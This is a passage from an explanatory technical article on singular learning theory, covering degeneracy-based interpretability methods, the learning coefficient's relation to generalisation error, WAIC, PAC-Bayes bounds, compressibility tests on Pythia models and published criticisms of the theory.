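Another approach uses degeneracy to find better units of analysis. Individual neurons often respond to many unrelated inputs, and circuits seldom have clear boundaries. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks are hard to interpret partly because many weights can change without affecting what the network computes. A description that ignored these changes might be easier to understand.

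They saw three problems with using the LLC for this purpose. Weights with equal loss can compute different functions, in practice a network is rarely at an exact minimum, and the LLC counts only exact degeneracy. To address the first two, they proposed a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and those of the original. It is zero only if the outputs agree on all the training data. As with Furman and Lau's relabelling, the original weights are always a minimum of this loss.

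For the third problem, they measured the exponent at a chosen tolerance instead of letting the tolerance shrink to zero:

$$\lambda(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon\,\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\log V(\varepsilon).$$

One example from Bushnaq and colleagues is the loss $c^2w^2 + w^4$ with a small $c$. The ordinary learning coefficient is $1/2$, because the quadratic term dominates when $w$ is very close to zero. But if $c$ is 0.1, the quartic term dominates at tolerances well above 0.0001, and the exponent there is close to $1/4$. For a network that training has left slightly noisy, the value at a realistic tolerance may be more informative, but they leave open how to choose that tolerance.

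They then looked for features of a network that create this freedom, and identified three:

- The activations in a layer may be linearly dependent across the training data. The next layer's weights can then change in some directions without affecting its inputs.
- The gradients passed back to a layer may be linearly dependent, so some changes in that layer make no difference to the final output.
- Several ReLUs in a layer may be active on exactly the same inputs. They then behave like a linear layer, and the network can mix their contributions in many equivalent ways.

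Bushnaq and colleagues used this analysis to develop the Interaction Basis, a set of coordinates for the activations that removes the first two kinds of freedom. They proved that some kinds of degeneracy are linked to sparser interactions between features, and presented some evidence that interactions would be sparser in such coordinates. They also gave what they call a heuristic argument that networks made of separate modules are likely to be more degenerate, and used it to build a method for finding modules. They do not expect their three sources to account for all the degeneracy in real networks.

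*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which describes a network's weights as a combination of simple components and tries to use as few of them as possible on any one input. If the network can do without a component on some inputs, the weights are degenerate in that direction for those inputs, even if the component is essential for others. The refined LLC can also measure degeneracy on part of the data, but the researcher has to choose that part in advance, whereas parameter decomposition searches for the directions and the relevant inputs together. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) decomposes the local loss landscape to look for circuits that are also active on only some inputs.

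## What the learning coefficient says about generalisation

Taking a network apart does not show how well it will predict new examples. Singular learning theory shows that, after $n$ training examples, an ideal Bayesian learner's expected loss on new examples is about $\lambda/n$ above the lowest loss the model can reach, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. It is much less clear how far this result applies to networks trained in practice.

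### The expected error of a Bayesian learner

A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging over its whole posterior:

$$p^*(x) = \int p(x \mid w)\,p(w \mid D_n)\,dw.$$

Let $G_n$ be the loss of this averaged prediction on new examples, minus the lowest population loss $L(w_0)$. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, gives the result

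$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = \frac{\lambda}{n} + o\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right),$$

where the last term shrinks faster than $1/n$.

The $\lambda/n$ term comes from the free energy formula. The learner's loss on the next example is $F_{n+1} - F_n$, because the probability it gives that example is the ratio of two normalising constants. On average, the accuracy term in the free energy grows by $L(w_0)$ with each example, and the complexity term grows by $\lambda\log(n+1) - \lambda\log n$, which is about $\lambda/n$.

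The theorem needs the same conditions as the free energy formula, including independent examples, analytic log-probabilities and limited noise. The new examples must also come from the same distribution as the training data.

In an invented example with $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the expected excess loss is 0.001, so the learner gives the correct outcome about 0.1 per cent less probability than the best weights do. A regular model with three million parameters has $\lambda = 1{,}500{,}000$, and the same formula gives an excess loss of 1.5, which divides the probability by about 4.5. The second number is not a prediction, since the formula assumes far more examples than such a model would have here. But it shows why someone counting parameters would expect large networks to generalise badly, and why a low $\lambda$ would change that expectation.

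### Training error, the singular fluctuation and WAIC

Classical theory is mostly about the gap between training error and test error, and $\lambda$ does not determine that gap. A second quantity does, the singular fluctuation $\nu$. It measures how much the posterior's weight settings disagree about the training examples. For each example, take the variance of $\log p(x_i \mid w)$ over the posterior, and add these up:

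$$V_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Var}_w\left[\log p(x_i \mid w)\right].$$

For large $n$, $\nu$ is half the average of $V_n$. The expected excess loss on the training examples is $(\lambda - 2\nu)/n$, so the expected gap is $2\nu/n$. In a regular model that can represent the truth, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ both equal $d/2$, and the gap is $d/n$.

This leads to a practical way of estimating test loss without test data. Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion, or WAIC, adds the measured disagreement to the training loss:

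$$\mathrm{WAIC} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p^*(x_i) + \frac{V_n}{n}.$$

Its average equals the average test loss, up to terms smaller than $1/n$. Calculating it doesn't require knowing $\lambda$, $\nu$ or the true distribution, but it does require good samples from the posterior.

Watanabe tried it on a tanh network with three inputs, three hidden units, three outputs and 18 weights. The data came from a network with only one hidden unit, so two units were redundant. The table gives averages over 100 data sets of 200 examples each, relative to the loss of the true function.

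| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Error on new examples | 0.0264 |
| Error on the training examples | −0.0511 |
| Error according to WAIC | 0.0278 |
| Error according to leave-one-out cross-validation | 0.0298 |
| Value for a regular model, $d/2n$ | 0.045 |

The training error is negative because the learner fits some of the noise. Watanabe reports $\lambda \approx 5.6$, which gives a predicted error of 0.028, but that value of $\lambda$ comes from the measured errors, so it is not an independent check. Counting directions gives a rough independent check. The data fix the six weights of the useful unit, and setting the output weights of both spare units to zero fixes six more. Each of these twelve directions adds one half, so $\lambda$ is at most 6 and the predicted error is at most 0.030. The measured error is consistent with that limit and well below the regular value.

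WAIC estimates the test error correctly on average, but the two vary in opposite directions from sample to sample. Watanabe proved that the test error and the cross-validation error add up to about $2\lambda/n$ on every large sample, so if chance makes one lower than usual, the other must be higher. WAIC behaves almost exactly like cross-validation, and in the experiment its correlation with the test error was −0.87.

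The value $\lambda/n$ applies to predictions averaged over the posterior, so it is too optimistic for a trained network, which is a single setting of the weights. The expected excess loss of one setting drawn from the posterior is $(\lambda+\nu)/n$, or about 0.068 with Watanabe's estimates. Averaging helps because different settings make different mistakes. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) reports better generalisation even when only the final layers were Bayesian.

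### An average is not a guarantee

The $\lambda/n$ result describes an average over data sets as $n$ grows. It does not specify how large $n$ must be for the approximation to be accurate, and the error for a particular data set can be higher than the average. A generalisation bound only limits the error from above, but it holds at a stated sample size with a stated probability.

PAC-Bayes bounds are the closest relatives of Watanabe's result, because they also concern distributions over weights. Take an error measure between 0 and 1, such as the share of wrong answers, and fix a prior $P$ before seeing the data. In a standard version, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every distribution $Q$ over weights satisfies

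$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L(w)] \le \mathbb{E}_Q[L_n(w)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The learner need not be Bayesian, and the loss need not be analytic. *Semantic Space Search Trajectory Networks* (2026) cites an argument that bounds of this type can explain why models with more parameters than examples succeed.

The learning coefficient can appear in such a bound too. If $Q$ is the Bayesian posterior, the free energy formula implies that $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is about $\lambda\log n$. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and a million examples, the square root comes to 0.083, which is far above 0.001 but still informative. With the regular value of 1,500,000, it comes to 3.2, which is useless as a bound because the error cannot exceed 1. A low $\lambda$ therefore helps under both approaches, although this calculation relies on an asymptotic estimate and so is not a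 guarantee.

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove a bound that contains the local coefficient directly. It covers any training method that ends within a small distance $r$ of a best setting $w_0$. With high probability, every $w$ in that neighbourhood satisfies

$$L(w) \le L_n(w) + 96\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda(w_0)\,MB}{n}} + Cr^2 + \eta,$$

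where $B$ is the largest possible loss, $M$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and $C$ is another constant. The margin $\eta$ can be smaller if one accepts a higher chance of failure.

The bound is an advance because it does not require a posterior, but it is very loose. With $M = B = 1$ and $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the square-root term is 4.3 at a million examples and falls below 1 only after about 18 million. The term $Cr^2$ does not shrink with more data. The bound also assumes that training has brought the weights close to the best ones for the whole population, which is much of what a theory of generalisation should explain.

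The proof also gives little reason to prefer $\lambda$ to ordinary curvature. Muta and Imaizumi first derive a bound that depends on the rank of the Hessian, then replace the rank with $2\lambda$, which is never smaller. Near one solution of a linear network in their paper, the rank is 12 and $2\lambda$ is 14, so the earlier bound is slightly tighter.

### More parameters than examples

Having more parameters than examples does not by itself invalidate the $\lambda/n$ formula. Adding a million weights that have no effect on the output changes neither the learner's predictions nor $\lambda$. The problem is that the theorem holds for a fixed network as $n$ grows without limit, while real networks are enormous and their data sets finite.

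Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that, in the worst case, the number of examples needed before the formula becomes accurate could grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Exact degeneracy is also fragile, because a small mismatch between what a network can compute and the true function usually adds a little curvature to directions that would otherwise be degenerate. In the limit of infinite data, that curvature would affect learning, so the $\lambda$ in the theorem would be the higher, nearly regular value, while a lower value would describe the learner at realistic sample sizes.

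One of Vaintrob's examples is a linear network that approximates a weight matrix by a product of two others. The matrix's singular values measure the strength of its independent directions. The theory gives a low $\lambda$ if some singular values are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. Vaintrob reports that in real weight matrices most singular values shrink gradually, with the $i$-th roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ for $\alpha$ between about 0.3 and 0.5. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, the 100th is only 0.4 per cent larger than the 101st. A direction of strength $s$ begins to matter once $n$ is around $1/s^2$, so the effective number of directions keeps growing as data accumulate. According to Vaintrob, treating the smaller singular values as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy.

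The other example is modular addition with a squared-error loss. Vaintrob cites a mean-field analysis, which treats each neuron as a random draw from a common distribution. Its predictions match experiments, and the leading term of the free energy comes from that distribution rather than from any one degenerate solution.

The successful tests do not resolve this objection, because in both cases the examples far outnumber the parameters. The free energy formula predicted the switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples in a network with 18 parameters. Watanabe used 200 examples with a tanh network that also has 18 parameters.

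Vaintrob still values the experiments with the LLC estimator, but treats them as measurements of how the loss responds to noise at a chosen scale. On this view, an estimate can be informative about a large network even if $\lambda/n$ predicts its error poorly.

### Whether the coefficient tracks compressibility

If $\lambda$ measures how much information a solution contains, networks with a high LLC should be hard to compress. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested this on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, far larger than those in earlier LLC studies.

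They first proved a theorem about codes that transmit data in two parts, a model and then the data encoded with that model. There is such a code whose length exceeds the ideal by the complexity terms of the free energy formula, plus a term that does not grow. A less formal argument connects this to rounding the weights. A network with $d$ weights should need about

$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

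bits per weight to keep the rise in loss below $\varepsilon$.

Urdshals and colleagues then compressed checkpoints from each training run until the loss had risen by 0.5 and compared the result with the estimated LLC.

| Method | Result as the LLC rose |
|---|---|
| Rounding weights to a limited set of values | The network needed more values |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | The network mostly needed more parameters, but the curve flattened late in training for the largest model |
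| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | The network mostly tolerated less noise |
| Adding equally strong noise to every weight | No simple pattern |
| Removing attention heads and retraining | Results too irregular to compare |

Rounding gave the closest match, with straight-line fits accounting for at least 98 per cent of the variation ($R^2 \geq 0.98$). However, the fits leave out some checkpoints, and each covers a single model during training. Both quantities rise during training, and plotting the number of values against the training step gives curves of much the same shape, so the match may reflect a shared trend. Comparing models that differ in LLC at the same training step would be a harder test.

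The experiment also tests the direction of the effect rather than the formula. The estimated LLCs are in the hundreds. With an LLC of 500 and a billion weights, the formula gives 0.0000005 bits per weight at the chosen tolerance, whereas rounding each weight separately takes at least one bit per weight. The paper also applies the straight line to the number of bits in one place and to the number of values in another. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values.

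These results are useful evidence that the estimates respond to something real in large models. They are weaker evidence about generalisation, which Urdshals and colleagues did not measure. Compressible networks have better generalisation guarantees because fewer networks have short descriptions. But such a guarantee covers the compressed network, which gives the correct token about 40 per cent less probability than the original if compression raises the loss by 0.5.

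### Tests against measured error

Few studies have directly tested whether the LLC predicts test error, and none so far is decisive. Muta and Imaizumi describe the link between the LLC and generalisation as empirical until now, citing mainly Lau and colleagues. In those experiments, changing the learning rate, batch size or momentum moved the LLC in the direction expected of a complexity measure. This links the LLC to training settings that also affect generalisation. No large study seems to have trained many networks to the same training loss and checked whether the LLC predicts their test error after controlling for those settings.

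A lower LLC is a reason to expect better generalisation only when the solutions being compared fit the training data equally well. Within a single training run, the LLC usually rises while the test loss falls, as it did in the language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied.

*On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024) examines another geometric measure, based on the shape of the path that the weights trace during training. The measure correlated with the generalisation gap across networks trained with different learning rates and batch sizes. But in the classification experiments, the ratio of learning rate to batch size was also strongly correlated with the gap, so the geometric measure may only have reflected these settings.

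Related criteria from statistics have a mixed record. Takeuchi's information criterion corrects the training loss using the curvature of the loss and the variation in its gradients. In *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026), an approximation to it tracked the generalisation gap well when parameters greatly outnumbered examples, where training is close to lazy. For four kinds of network trained on a small set of handwritten digits, the rank correlations with the gap ranged from −0.63 to 0.28, and three of the four had the wrong sign.

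It is feasible to compare $\lambda/n$ directly with measured generalisation gaps, but nobody has done so in a large network. *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2025) makes such a comparison for a different estimate of the gap, which it derives from the course of gradient descent without using learning coefficients. The estimate agreed closely with the measured gaps in most of the experiments.

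For a language model, $\lambda/n$ may also capture only a small part of the error. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, the LLC rose by about 58 over 5 billion tokens of training. Tokens in the same text are not independent, so Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full context as one example. With contexts of 1,000 tokens, $n$ is 5 million and $\lambda/n$ is about 0.00001 per context. The test loss fell by 0.34 per token in the last stage of training alone, which is far more than $\lambda/n$ would be even if the true coefficient were a thousand times higher. Most of the error that remained before that stage was there because training had not yet found better solutions, and $\lambda/n$ does not include this error.

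### Why the coefficient should be low on real tasks

Even if the formula did apply, one would still have to explain why $\lambda$ is low for the tasks that people give to neural networks, as Joar Skalse objected in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). A network can represent many functions that fit its training data, most of which generalise badly. Which one it learns depends on the prior and on the parameter–function map, which assigns a function to each setting of the weights. Skalse argued that the theory abstracts away from both, so it cannot explain why the functions that an architecture favours suit real problems. The theory's guarantee of good generalisation with unlimited data also seemed unremarkable to him, because classical theory already provides one for any class of functions with finite capacity.

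To illustrate the objection, Skalse described a model with 15 parameters:

$$f(x) = \theta_1 + \theta_2\theta_3\,x + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6\,x^2 + \theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}\,x^3 + \theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}\,x^4.$$

Given the single data point (1, 1), a sensible learner would choose the constant $f(x) = 1$. Skalse claimed that $x^4$ has a lower learning coefficient, because its parameters can change in more ways without altering the function.

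The example does not work as described. If either function is the truth and the data cover many values of $x$, each of the five polynomial coefficients adds one half to $\lambda$, however many parameters it multiplies together, so $\lambda$ is 5/2 for both functions. The multiplicity even favours the constant, at 11 against 7. If the data contain only $x = 1$, $\lambda$ is 1/2 at every solution. The general point still holds, because Lau and colleagues' model with an eighth power does give a random lookup table a lower coefficient than the identity function.

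Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to a different step. The learning coefficient depends on the true distribution, the prior and the parameter–function map, so the theory does not ignore the map. Forré compared $\lambda/n$ with what the VC dimension provides for classification, but said that $\lambda/n$ describes the average case and accounts for the particular task. Accounting for the task is an advantage because the VC dimension is the same for true and random labels, while $\lambda$ can differ between them.

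Daniel Murfet, a co-author of many of the LLC experiments, split the puzzle of generalisation into two questions in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. The first is how a model with more parameters than examples can generalise at all, when criteria such as the BIC suggest that it should not. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering this, apart from doubts about large-sample formulas, the noise condition and the difference between SGD and a posterior. The second is why neural networks do generalise on natural data. The theory only replaces this question with the question of why $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are low for such networks and data. Skalse accepted this as an accurate statement of the criticism.

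They still disagreed about how much the reduction achieves. Skalse preferred to study the parameter–function map directly. On this view, the probability that random weights produce a given function falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity, and SGD behaves much like random sampling from the weights that fit the data. Experiments by Mingard and colleagues support the claim about SGD for small networks. Murfet called SLT's treatment of generalisation incomplete and wrote that "SLT is not yet a theory of deep learning". He saw its main value in explaining phase transitions and the emergence of structure.

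Another commenter sketched the start of an answer to the second part. If a narrow network generated the data, a wider network trained on them has spare units, which lower $\lambda$. The coefficient is therefore low when a few of the network's units can represent the truth. Skalse replied that this assumes the world resembles a small neural network, which is close to what needs explaining.

Aoyagi later derived formulas for $\lambda$ in deep linear and three-layer ReLU networks, but Watanabe wrote in 2026 that there is still no general account of how $\lambda$ depends on network size. None of these results concerns natural images or text.

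### Inputs unlike the training data

Skalse and Murfet mostly discussed ordinary test error, whereas people often study circuits to predict behaviour on inputs that were not in the training data. The $\lambda/n$ result applies to such inputs only in a limited way. If the correct answers follow the same rule, but the inputs come from a new distribution in which no input is more than $c$ times as common as in training, the expected excess loss is at most $c$ times as large. For the illustrative excess loss of 0.001 and $c = 100$, the limit is 0.1. If the new inputs never occurred in training, $c$ is infinite and the result gives no limit.

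This applies to the bracket strings, such as ")(", that Wang and Murfet left out of their training data. The coefficient could still matter indirectly, by influencing whether a network learns to count brackets or to check nesting, but predicting the network's answer to ")(" requires studying its circuit or testing it.

Language models raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet explain abilities models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They also consider it too weak to describe what a pretrained model can do when it writes a long answer to a prompt, because the text it must then model does not behave like independent samples from the training data.
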